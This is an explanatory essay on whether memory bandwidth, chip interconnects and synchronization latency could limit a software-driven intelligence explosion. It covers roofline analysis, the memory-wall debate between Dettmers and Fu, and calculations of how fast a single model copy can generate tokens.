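# Whether memory bandwidth and data movement limit a software-driven intelligence explosion

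## The question and the computing concepts behind it

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems that improve AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build even better ones. AI companies have begun to automate that design work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems at Anthropic did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August.

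Some critics argue that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is ruled out by the memory wall, engineers' term for the widening gap between computing speed and memory speed. An AI chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs, whether from its own memory or from other chips.

### Why the definition holds hardware fixed

Doubts about an intelligence explosion have often centred on how quickly AI could build better chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how better algorithms, training methods and data can instead raise performance on existing chips.

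The software route is also the quickest. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and refining an existing one takes much less. A new chip design needs many months of production before it adds much to the chips already installed, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats the quantity of chips as constant because hardware is unlikely to become part of the feedback loop over the short periods that worry people. Tadepalli also holds the number of human researchers constant, and counts growth as an intelligence explosion only if the growth rate of AI technology keeps rising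 as the technology improves, so a single jump in speed when AI workers replace human ones would not qualify, however large.

Better software can get more work out of a fixed stock of chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so it doubles if better software gets twice as much out of each chip. Software here includes methods for running models more efficiently on existing hardware, so an AI system that finds a way for a model to read less memory contributes to the loop. The memory objection starts from what software cannot change, which is how many bytes the memory holds, how many it delivers per second, and how fast the links between chips are.

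### How a chip runs a language model

A language model consists mainly of weights, numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, a processor multiplies the numbers that represent it by the model's weights and adds up the products. The processor has room for very little data beside its arithmetic units, so the weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass between this memory and the processor.

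Large models do not fit in the memory of a single chip. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, models a piece of silicon from the company's Blackwell generation with 96 gigabytes of HBM. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 405 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each. Engineers therefore spread such a model over several chips, which exchange partial results many times for every token. The interconnect, the links that carry this traffic, has its own bandwidth and also a latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives.

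Running the model has two phases. In prefill, the chips process all the input tokens together. In decode, they produce the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, the chips store intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value (KV) cache, which they read again for each new token. Davies and colleagues calculate that for Llama 3 405B, one user with a context of 64,000 tokens needs 15.75 gigabytes of cache, and 32 such users need 504 gigabytes, which is more than the model's weights take up.

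An automated researcher would be a copy of a model, meaning one running stream of thought with its own KV cache. Many copies can share one set of weights. Current reasoning models generate long sequences of "thought" tokens before they answer, so a copy working on a research problem would do much of its thinking in decode.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Whether memory or arithmetic sets the pace depends on how much work a chip gets out of each byte it moves. That ratio is the arithmetic intensity of a computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per byte. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, who preferred the term operational intensity for traffic to main memory, turned it into a simple upper bound on speed:

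attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The bound, plotted against intensity, rises in a straight line and then goes flat. The corner, called the ridge point, marks the lowest intensity at which the chip can reach its peak speed. Programs to the left of it are memory-bound, meaning faster arithmetic would not help them, while programs to the right are compute-bound, meaning extra bandwidth would not help.

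In Williams and colleagues' graph, a two-core AMD processor has a ridge point of about 1 operation per byte. Its four-core successor has a ridge point of 4.4, because it has slightly more than four times the arithmetic speed with the same memory bandwidth. The Blackwell-class die that Davies and colleagues model can do 2.25 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and read 4 terabytes per second, which gives a ridge point of about 560 operations per byte. The comparison with the AMD processors is loose, since their figures are for 64-bit numbers, but the order of magnitude of the increase is clear enough.

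Suppose this die is decoding for a single user, with a model of 70 billion 8-bit weights that just fits into its memory. For each token, every weight occupies one byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is 2 operations per byte. At 4 terabytes per second, the roofline limit is 8 TFLOP/s, about 0.4% of the peak. Reading the 70 gigabytes of weights takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the 140 billion operations take about 0.06 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, even before counting the time needed to read the KV cache.

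### Why decode hits the limit and prefill and training usually do not

The remedy is to serve a batch of users in one pass over the weights, so that the die uses each weight more than once per reading. A batch of *B* users raises the intensity to about 2*B*, which reaches the ridge point at around 280 users. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, derives similar thresholds for other chips, 240 tokens for one of Google's processors and about 300 for NVIDIA's older H100. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers hardly changes the threshold, because the chip then reads half as many bytes but also calculates about twice as fast.

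The threshold is measured in tokens, which can come from one user or many, so memory bandwidth usually doesn't limit prefill. A 2,000-token input from a single user lets the chip use each weight it reads 2,000 times. Training avoids the limit for the same reason. In the textbook's example, a training batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, divided among 128 chips, gives each chip about 16,000 tokens, far above the threshold of around 300. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, therefore class prefill with training as inherently parallel work that is often compute-bound.

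During decode, each copy of a model processes one token at a time, so only other copies can fill the batch. Batching helps less than it could because, although the copies share the weights, each user needs a separate KV cache, as *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec, explains. An exercise in the textbook shows that if every member of a batch needs its own matrix, both the operations and the bytes grow in proportion to the batch size, so the intensity stays near 2. Davies and colleagues find higher intensities for real models with 32 users, about 42 for Llama 3 405B and about 90 for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Against a ridge point of 560, these would still leave the arithmetic units at only about 7% and 16% of their peak.

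Data movement can sometimes limit training too. Training by trial and error, now common for mathematics and programming, requires the model to generate attempts to learn from, which it does through decode. The interconnect also has its own roofline, which can limit training. In the textbook's example, two chips split a matrix multiplication and swap partial sums over a link that carries 45 gigabytes per second. To keep their arithmetic units busy, they need almost 4,400 operations for each byte sent over the link, compared with only 240 for each byte moved to or from the same processor's memory. In this case, a wider model, with larger matrices, raises the number of operations per byte, but a bigger batch does not, because the traffic grows with it.

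Neither roofline includes time spent waiting. When many chips combine partial results, each combination takes some minimum time, called synchronization latency, however little data they exchange. Davies and colleagues add this latency as a separate term, so the time per token is the longer of the computing time and the memory time, plus any waiting that can't overlap with other work. More memory bandwidth shortens only the memory time, so in a fast enough system, waiting takes up most of the time per token.

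### The sceptical argument in premises

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers's doubts about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence start from "the physical reality of computation". An argument of this type against a software intelligence explosion has the following steps.

1. Runaway progress in AI software needs AI workers that are either very fast or very numerous.
2. Fast workers and numerous workers both depend on moving data, from memory to the arithmetic units and from chip to chip.
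3. The capacity of hardware to move data improves slowly.
4. Software cannot remove the need to move data.
5. Therefore the feedback loop stalls before it becomes an explosion.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but how many workers the loop needs is an open question. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands, so data movement would have to reduce the estimate greatly before labour became scarce by present standards.

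The third premise matters less than it appears to. In a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same by definition, so their bandwidth is fixed. The historical record of slow growth is still relevant to how wide the gap is at the start, and to how much new chips could help if the explosion lasts long enough for them to arrive.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is true in a sense too weak to support the conclusion. Every program must read something from memory to produce a token, but the loop stalls only if software also runs out of ways to reduce the reading. On a memory-bound chip, halving the bytes moved per token doubles the number of tokens per second, just as halving the arithmetic would on a compute-bound chip. Such a saving raises effective compute like any other. The dispute is therefore about how many such halvings remain and how much research each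 one requires.

### Where the limit could bind

Data movement could limit a software-driven intelligence explosion in four ways. It could limit how fast a single copy of the AI generates tokens, since each token has to wait for the chips to read the weights and the cache and to synchronize. It could also limit how many copies run at once, because each needs memory for its cache and a share of the bandwidth. Training runs may be limited in size, or may take longer, if chips spend more of their time exchanging results as developers add more chips. Finally, data movement could slow experiments. AI researchers have to test ideas on real chips, so slow tests would delay even a large, fast workforce.

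Some of these limits are easier for a developer to trade against each other than others. Larger batches let a fixed set of chips run more copies, though each runs more slowly, so total thought can still be plentiful when individual copies are slow. A shortage of experiments is harder to make up for if thought cannot replace them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this point about computing power in general, arguing that a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion only if compute and research labour are complements, so that an abundance of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

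### Three kinds of limit

A limit that slows AI improvement may still allow an explosion, depending on how it enters the feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes and then criticizes a common model of this loop, in which the speed of improvement equals *k* × *A*^*p*. Here *A* is the level of AI, *k* is a constant, and the exponent *p* measures how strongly the current level affects the speed of further improvement. If *p* is greater than 1, growth outpaces every exponential.

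The mildest limit slows progress by a constant factor, lowering *k* without changing *p*. If *k* falls by half, every milestone takes twice as long, but progress still accelerates under the same condition as before. The low utilization of chips in decode could well be a limit of this kind. Existing measurements of AI progress already come from chips that spend much of their time waiting for memory, so they partly account for a handicap that stays the same size, though not for one that grows.

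A more serious limit lowers *p* by weakening each round of gains. This could happen if AI researchers kept finding ways to save arithmetic but found fewer and fewer ways to save data movement, so that each improvement allowed less extra research than the one before. Progress can feed itself only if efficiency doubles more than once whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings, so losing a tenth of each round's gains would bring it below that threshold, to 0.96. But the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which is too wide to show whether a loss of that size would matter.

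The remaining limits set a ceiling, and their effect depends on how high it is. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. If data movement made the ceiling ten times lower, 12 orders of magnitude would remain, and the explosion would be nearly as large. A ceiling just above the present level would prevent it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between ceilings and weaker gains for physical compute as a whole. In its account, a shortage can restrict which capabilities a developer can deploy without changing the strength of self-improvement, but more compute can also change that strength, for instance by shortening development cycles.

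A ceiling can also apply to the pace of progress instead of its level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models a case in which unlimited AI labour on a fixed stock of chips speeds up software progress by at most about thirtyfold, and concludes that such a cap would probably limit progress only in the late stages of an explosion. Ord arrives at a similar limit because the time needed to go once around the loop seems unlikely to shrink to zero. If a training run or a round of experiments has a minimum duration because chips can exchange results only so fast, and each round improves AI by a fixed proportion, progress would settle into a steady exponential that could be far faster than today's but would no longer accelerate.

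## Why memory lags arithmetic, and the claim that this rules out runaway progress

The term "memory wall" goes back to Wulf and McKee's short 1995 note, *Hitting the Memory Wall*. By their figures, processors were getting about 80% faster each year, while DRAM, the standard main memory of computers and the type of memory stacked in today's HBM, was getting only about 7% faster.

Processors hide slow memory behind a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps data close to the arithmetic units. If a fraction *p* of memory accesses find their data in the cache, the average access time is

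t_avg = *p* × t_c + (1 − *p*) × t_m

where t_c is the access time of the cache and t_m that of DRAM. However rare the misses are, the second term eventually dominates if t_m keeps growing relative to t_c. Wulf and McKee assumed that 1% of accesses miss and that a miss initially takes four times as long as a hit. The average access would then take 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. Since about one instruction in five uses memory, they put the wall at five cycles. Beyond that point a faster processor would not finish a program any sooner.

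They knew of several remedies but thought each was a one-time boost that would only delay the wall. They also called their own prediction "probably wrong too", because earlier forecasts of the end of progress in computing had rested on hidden assumptions that later proved false.

Ertl's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* disputes the assumption that the cache miss rate stays constant. The number of unavoidable misses depends on how much memory a program touches and hardly at all on how many instructions it executes, and programmers can rearrange their software to reuse data while it is in the cache. Ertl accepts that the speed gap between processors and memory is real but concludes that it limits only some programs.

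Decoding for a single user is one of those programs, because the weights it rereads for every token are far too large for a cache. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, timed this on an Intel server processor. GPT-2, which writes one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes all its tokens together, although the two models are about the same size and did about the same amount of arithmetic. Batching is a remedy of the kind Ertl describes.

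### How fast the gap has grown

Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of interconnects between chips rose 30-fold. The ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth therefore rose 600-fold for DRAM and 2,000-fold for interconnects. Ma and Patterson report a smaller gap for NVIDIA's chips, whose 64-bit arithmetic speed rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

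| Comparison | Arithmetic, per year | Memory, per year | Time for the gap to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulf and McKee, rates assumed in 1995 | 80% | 7% (DRAM speed) | 1.3 years |
| Gholami and colleagues, 20 years of servers | 73% | 26% (DRAM bandwidth) | 2.2 years |
| Ma and Patterson, NVIDIA chips, 2012–2022 | 55% | 33% (memory bandwidth) | 4.5 years |

Number formats probably explain much of the difference between the last two rows. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in computing capability, which a comparison of 64-bit speeds leaves out. AI developers use the narrower formats, so the 64-bit comparison understates the gap they face. But narrower numbers also take fewer bytes, so some of the gain in arithmetic came with less data movement.

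Memory bandwidth has also grown faster than Wulf and McKee expected of DRAM, largely because engineers changed how they connect the memory. Ma and Patterson list six generations of HBM, over which bandwidth per stack rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026. NVIDIA also went from four stacks on its Volta chip to eight on its new Rubin chip, so the maximum bandwidth per chip rose from about 1.2 to 16.4 terabytes per second. HBM was a one-time boost in Wulf and McKee's sense, but engineers have extended it for more than a decade.

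### Why moving data is harder to improve than arithmetic

Smaller transistors make arithmetic units smaller and let them use less energy. They improve wires much less when those wires have to cross the same chip or reach a memory stack beside it, because the distance stays the same.

Moving data takes more energy the farther it travels. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) reports that multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 210 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). Reading 64 bits, or four such numbers, takes 7,500 femtojoules from a small memory on the chip and 350,000 from HBM2, a generation of HBM introduced in 2016. Fetching one number from HBM2 therefore takes about 400 times as much energy as multiplying it.

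Newer memory uses only modestly less energy per bit. *RPU* (2026), a design study for a chip that runs reasoning models, cites 3,440 femtojoules per bit for HBM3E, against about 5,500 for HBM2. At the HBM3E figure, reading 4 terabytes per second, as the Blackwell-class die described earlier does, takes about 110 watts. Ten times the bandwidth would take about 1,100 watts, so a developer who wants much more bandwidth per chip also has to shorten the distance the data travels or provide much more power and cooling.

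Distance also makes larger caches slower, because their data lie farther from the arithmetic units. Tim Dettmers, who studies efficient deep learning at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, points out that a processor's three levels of cache all use the same technology, yet the larger levels are slower. A cache that holds four times as many bits is roughly twice as wide, so a signal has about twice as far to go. Dettmers says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, whereas *RPU* models the energy as proportional to distance, at 0.2 picojoules per bit per millimetre inside a memory chip. On either account, engineers can't make a cache that holds a big model and is as fast as a small cache.

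The connections to outside memory also need room along the edge of the chip, which engineers call the shoreline. If a square chip doubles in width, it has four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge. According to *MemExplorer* (2026), each outside memory device needs 4 to 15 millimetres of edge, which limits the number of devices even if power is unlimited. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026), a study of where to place the circuits that control HBM, gives the bandwidth of the present type of connection as 2.05 terabits per second per millimetre of edge. At that density, an 8-millimetre connection carries about 2 terabytes per second, the full speed of one current HBM stack.

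Engineers can relax the edge limit. According to *Mozart* (2025), a framework for building processors from several small chips, dividing one square chip into *N* smaller squares multiplies the total edge by the square root of *N*, so four small chips have twice the edge of one large one. *Beyond Host-Side Control* describes a denser link that carries 10.5 terabits per second per millimetre, counting both directions. *The Future of Memory* (2025) attributes HBM's advantage to its greater number of connections. Ordinary memory modules connect through a circuit board with room for few copper traces, and twelve modules together deliver 4.3 terabits per second to a processor. A single HBM stack sits in the same package as the processor, has over a thousand pins, and delivers more than twice as much.

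The most radical way to shorten the distance data travels is to keep everything on one piece of silicon. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, and *The xPU-athalon* (2026) measured that sending a byte between two NVIDIA H100 chips takes up to 74,433 times as much energy as moving one within the Cerebras processor. That is a best case, because it compares movement between two devices with movement inside one. Cerebras and Groq originally hoped to avoid external memory, but Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew the memory on their chips and that both companies had to add external DRAM.

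Wires set a minimum energy for moving each bit, but software can change how many bits are fetched per token. Some engineers nonetheless describe the energy used to move data as a floor that no software can lower. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights needs 2.24 joules per token just to fetch them from low-power DRAM, at 20 picojoules per bit, and calls the energy needed to charge wires several millimetres long an insurmountable lower bound. With 4-bit weights, the same calculation gives 0.56 joules, and sharing each read among ten users would reduce that to 0.056 joules each, not counting their KV caches.

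### Dettmers's argument against runaway progress

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers builds on these physical facts, arguing that useful computation requires bringing distant information together and then transforming it locally. Smaller transistors keep making the local work more efficient, but data movement improves more slowly, and memory now takes up most of a chip's area. An engineer could easily put 10 exaflops (10 quintillion operations per second) on one chip, but memory could not supply data fast enough to use that capacity. Dettmers also considers the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, close to the physical optimum, because it combines local computation and the pooling of distant information in about the simplest way possible.

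According to Dettmers, the performance per dollar of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers could add only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, special units for multiplying matrices, HBM, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers expects no further meaningful improvement from the chips themselves, and he expects better ways of combining them in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

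Dettmers then appeals to a general law that linear progress needs exponential resources. The physical reason given is that resources take up space and interfere with each other as they accumulate, and the intellectual reason is that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones and so add little. Dettmers's main example is particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have still not shown what dark matter is. Dettmers argues that exponential improvement in GPUs offset the exponential cost of better AI, and that without it, costs will rise exponentially until scaling becomes physically infeasible.

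A superintelligent system would be subject to the same law. It might use resources better than people do, but each improvement would still require more of them than the last. Dettmers expects such a system to fill gaps in what AI can do rather than extend the frontier, producing incremental progress without a runaway effect.

This argument rests on two premises, either of which could be true without the other. The data-movement premise is that memory and wiring limit how much useful work a chip can do. The diminishing-returns premise is about research in any field, and would apply even if memory were infinitely fast. Slow memory alone would give AI a speed limit but would not show that progress towards that limit has to be slow. Dettmers relies on the diminishing-returns premise to get from "computation is physical" to "self-improvement does not run away".

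### Whether exponential costs prevent acceleration

Suppose Dettmers's law holds exactly, so that each equal step in capability requires twice the effective resources of the last. If the stock of chips is fixed, those doublings have to come from software. If software efficiency doubles every 12 months, capability rises linearly, by one step a year. But suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because better AI does more of the research. The tenth step then takes less than 5 months, and the infinite series of steps would fit into ten years. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer, the tenth step takes 28 months and progress keeps slowing.

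The law is true in all three cases, so we can't use it to predict which will happen. The outcome depends on whether the extra research capacity from each doubling outweighs the growing difficulty of the next.

Dettmers could reply that the law also governs the research that produces the doublings. This could mean that each doubling of research effort adds the same fixed amount to efficiency. If one doubling of effort raised efficiency from 1 to 2 times today's level, going from 2 to 4 would take two more doublings and going from 4 to 8 another four, so progress could not feed itself for long. It could instead mean that each doubling of efficiency multiplies the total research effort required by a constant. Progress can then feed itself if the constant is below two. Tadepalli's central estimate is just below that, at about 1.9, with a wide margin of error.

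The hardware features on Dettmers's list fit the second version better, since moving from 16-bit to 8-bit and then to 4-bit numbers roughly doubled arithmetic speed each time. Dettmers's stronger point is that the list is short. Even if each feature multiplies efficiency, the gains stop when there are no new features left to add, and numbers can't get much narrower than 4 bits. But Wulf and McKee thought much the same about one-time boosts in 1995, and engineers kept finding new ones for 30 years.

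Dettmers grants that researchers can escape diminishing returns for a while by switching to less closely related problems. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason Dettmers left research on narrow number formats in 2024 to work on AI agents that repair software. At first, a small open model with 8 billion weights solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real bugs. Correcting the function names it had miscopied raised its score to 7%, ensuring that it closed its commands properly raised it to 14%, and further changes brought it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o then achieved. None of these changes required faster memory. They do fit Dettmers's description of filling gaps, since larger models could already do the task, but a small model that catches up with a much larger one also saves computing power, which raises effective compute.

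### Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers a week later in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, at the AI cloud company Together AI. According to the summary of his reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20% utilization, and running models often achieves only single digits. Fu also calls today's models lagging indicators, because developers trained them on older hardware and had yet to make full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

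Perfect utilization would make training about five times as productive, and a model running at 5% utilization twenty times as productive. These gains are large given Dettmers's view that serving models efficiently is largely a solved problem. But they are a small part of an intelligence explosion, since a factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, while Davidson and colleagues' estimate of 13 orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings.

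Utilization also measures arithmetic, so low utilization doesn't necessarily mean that a chip has spare capacity. In the earlier single-user example, the arithmetic units were almost idle while the memory was working at full speed, so better kernels could not help unless they read fewer bytes per token. Fu's figure for running models therefore partly reflects the memory wall. The training figure is better evidence of slack, because training usually does enough arithmetic per byte to keep the chips busy, although some of the loss may come from waiting for data from other chips. Neither figure shows how much of the loss better kernels could recover in practice.

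A developer with a fixed stock of chips can also benefit only once from the lag between hardware and models, by training a model that makes full use of the chips. Further gains would have to come from better software.

In January 2026, Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* They disagreed about how much performance was left to gain but agreed that AI agents had become useful for serious technical work. Fu said that agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he ranked among the hardest programming tasks. Dettmers said that AI should now write more than 90% of code and text, and that people who do not use agents will be left behind. Dettmers thus accepts that AI can take over much of the work of research, and doubts only that this work can keep producing large improvements.

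### One or two more years of scaling

In December 2025, Dettmers's essay also predicted that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. The first of those years has now passed, and AI capabilities have not plateaued. As one sign of this, Chan and colleagues report a sharp rise in automated research at Anthropic. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast posted on LessWrong, does predict that gains will shrink. On a logarithmic scale of effective compute, it puts the step from the leading models of 2028 to those of 2031 at about two-thirds of the step from 2026 to 2028. Even so, it suggests that this smaller step could match the gap between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its slightly older models Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

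The second year runs until December 2027, so the forecast could still come true. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* projected that data centres of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which will likely be possible by 2030, could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That projection assumes that chips will keep becoming more energy-efficient, which Dettmers denies. If Dettmers is right, the same power will support smaller runs than projected.

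An end to scaling would not by itself rule out a software intelligence explosion, which by definition adds no chips. The source of the 2026 gains matters more. If they came mostly from better software, it would be much harder to maintain that the software is already close to its physical optimum, though Dettmers could still be right that scaling is nearly over. Gains mostly from larger training runs would be little evidence of how far software can go on fixed hardware.

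## How fast a single copy can think

A language model generates its reasoning one token at a time. For each token, the chips pass data through the model's layers, which are successive blocks of weights, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and feeds it back in as input for the next pass. Within each pass, every layer needs the output of the layer before it, so more chips can share the work inside a layer but can't start the next layer early. Speculative decoding, in which a small helper model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, reduces the number of passes through the large model, but those passes still have to run in sequence.

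Slow data movement is hardest to get around when it limits the speed of a single copy. If each step of a problem depends on the step before, a developer can't make up for a slow copy by running more copies.

### The time needed for one token

Davies and colleagues calculate the fastest possible decoding speed with a mathematical model they call LIMINAL. Its central formula is

time per token = the larger of (computing time) and (memory time), plus synchronization time

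Computing time is the number of operations divided by the combined peak speed of the chips. Memory time is the size of the weights and the KV cache divided by the combined memory bandwidth. Chips can compute while they read, so only the longer of these two times counts. Synchronization time is the number of times the chips must combine partial results, multiplied by the latency of each combination.

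LIMINAL assumes three synchronizations per layer, one for each way it divides a layer's work among chips. Each takes 0.2 microseconds in a group of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in a larger group. These latencies come from fast, specialized interconnect chips rather than GPU clusters, so they are optimistic for most of today's systems.

Llama 3 405B is a useful example because Meta published its design in 2024, while the developers of today's leading models keep theirs secret. Suppose 128 of the Blackwell-class dies described earlier serve a single user. Together they read 512 terabytes per second, so one pass over the model's 405 gigabytes of 8-bit weights takes 0.79 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only about 0.003 milliseconds and does not affect the total. The model has 126 layers, so the dies synchronize 378 times per token, which adds 0.57 milliseconds. The total is 1.36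 milliseconds per token, or about 740 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues, who calculate the sizes slightly differently, get 776 tokens per second with a context of 4,000 tokens and 743 with a context of 128,000.

If the memory were infinitely fast, the 0.79 milliseconds would disappear but the 0.57 would remain. This copy would therefore be only 2.4 times as fast, producing at most about 1,760 tokens per second.

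Using fewer chips would reduce the time spent synchronizing, but it would add more time than it saved, because there would be less bandwidth for reading the weights. Eight dies spend only 0.08 milliseconds per token synchronizing, but they need 12.7 milliseconds to read the weights, which limits them to about 79 tokens per second. Cerebras (2026), which sells an alternative to GPUs, argues that adding GPUs eventually slows a response down, because each synchronization takes longer with every extra chip. This must happen at some number of chips, but for this model that number is well above eight dies. Even if each synchronization among 128 dies took 10 microseconds, they would still produce about 220 tokens per second.

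The cap also depends on the model's design. A model with half as many layers needs half as many synchronizations, so its cap is twice as high. Software can therefore raise the cap without any change to the wiring, provided that researchers can make shallower models equally capable.

### What faster hardware would change

Davies and colleagues applied LIMINAL to Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3, with contexts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and batches of 1 to 64 users. They compared five kinds of hardware and allowed at most 128 chips to share a layer. Two of the five keep everything in SRAM, the fast but bulky memory on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. The last column of the table gives the result of their formula for Llama 3 405B with a single user and no KV cache.

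| Hardware | Bandwidth per chip | Memory per chip | Llama 3 405B, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e (Blackwell-class die) | 4 TB/s | 96 GB | 740 |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 192 GB | 1,350 |
| DRAM stacked in 3D | 30 TB/s | 36 GB | 1,490 |
| SRAM only | 117 TB/s | 0.5 GB | 1,680 |
| Whole wafer with SRAM | 2,250 TB/s | 11 GB | 2,070 |

From the first row to the fourth, bandwidth rises 29-fold while speed rises only 2.3-fold. The wafer does better mainly because its parts synchronize in 0.8 microseconds instead of 1.5. Davies and colleagues conclude that doubling or quadrupling today's bandwidth would help a lot, but that beyond this, synchronization latency matters more.

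In the first version of the study, from 2025, no system with HBM3e reached 1,000 tokens per second on either of the two larger models with a long context. Systems with more advanced memory and wafer-scale chips reached between 1,500 and 2,800. To reach 10,000, developers would need smaller models, shorter contexts, or a way to produce several tokens in parallel.

Reaching 10,000 tokens per second is very hard because it leaves only 100 microseconds per token. In a group of eight dies, 378 fast synchronizations take up 76 of those microseconds. In the remaining 24, the dies can read about 0.8 gigabytes, roughly one five-hundredth of the yardstick model.

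Later results are much better for some models. *Serving Intelligence*, a talk by Sankaralingam, one of the study's four NVIDIA researchers, gives an almost unchanged speed for Llama 3 405B of 780 tokens per second on 128 GPUs with HBM3 memory. But the speed for DeepSeek-V3 rises from about 660 to 2,400. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its weights are divided into many groups, called experts, and only a few of them are used for any given token.

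The first version appears to have made DeepSeek-V3 read all its weights for every token, while the talk seems to count only the active ones. Reading all 671 gigabytes would take 1.31 milliseconds on 128 dies, and three synchronizations in each of the model's 61 layers would add 0.27 milliseconds, giving about 630 tokens per second. Reading only the 61 billion weights that the talk lists as active cuts the reading time to 0.12 milliseconds and raises the speed to about 2,500 tokens per second. Both speeds are close to the published ones.

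The hardware is the same in both calculations, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the number of bytes each token requires. The byte count also changes which limit matters most. In the second calculation, the dies spend about 70% of each token's time synchronizing, so faster links would help DeepSeek-V3 more than faster memory would.

Sankaralingam also raises the general estimates. According to the talk, established technology can "easily" reach 5,000 tokens per second for one user, while 50,000 or 100,000 would require new algorithms. The 5,000 figure is for GPT-OSS-120B, a small open model from OpenAI that uses about 5 billion weights per token, so it is weak evidence about the largest models. Still, in a short time the same research group raised the speed it considers out of reach for existing algorithms from 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per second.

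### The gap between the limit and real systems

LIMINAL leaves out software overhead and assumes that data always arrive from memory in time, so real systems are slower. How much slower depends on the programs that run on the chip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested this on the L4, a small NVIDIA GPU, by shrinking a model's weights from 16 bits to 4. If reading weights took up all the time, each step should have taken about a quarter as long. Two common methods cut the time per step from 62.3 milliseconds to only 59.4 and 45.2. A third method, with kernels tuned for that generation of chips, cut it to 17.4, close to the expected quarter.

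Engineers found similar slack on larger GPUs. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open software for running language models, reports on single-user decoding with Ling-3.0-flash, a mixture-of-experts model, on four Blackwell GPUs. Its engineers first raised the speed from 288 to 606 tokens per second, then reached 1,120 with a second form of speculative decoding. With only one user, the chips have no other work to do during delays, so every microsecond of overhead adds to the response time.

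These gains came from software alone, but once the software overhead is gone, only changes to the model itself can make a copy faster on the same chips.

### Why a full memory means a slow copy

Using 128 dies to serve a single user wastes most of their memory. Together the dies have 12.3 terabytes, and the weights of Llama 3 405B fill about 3% of it. A company that wants to make good use of its chips fills the rest with a larger model or with other users' KV caches.

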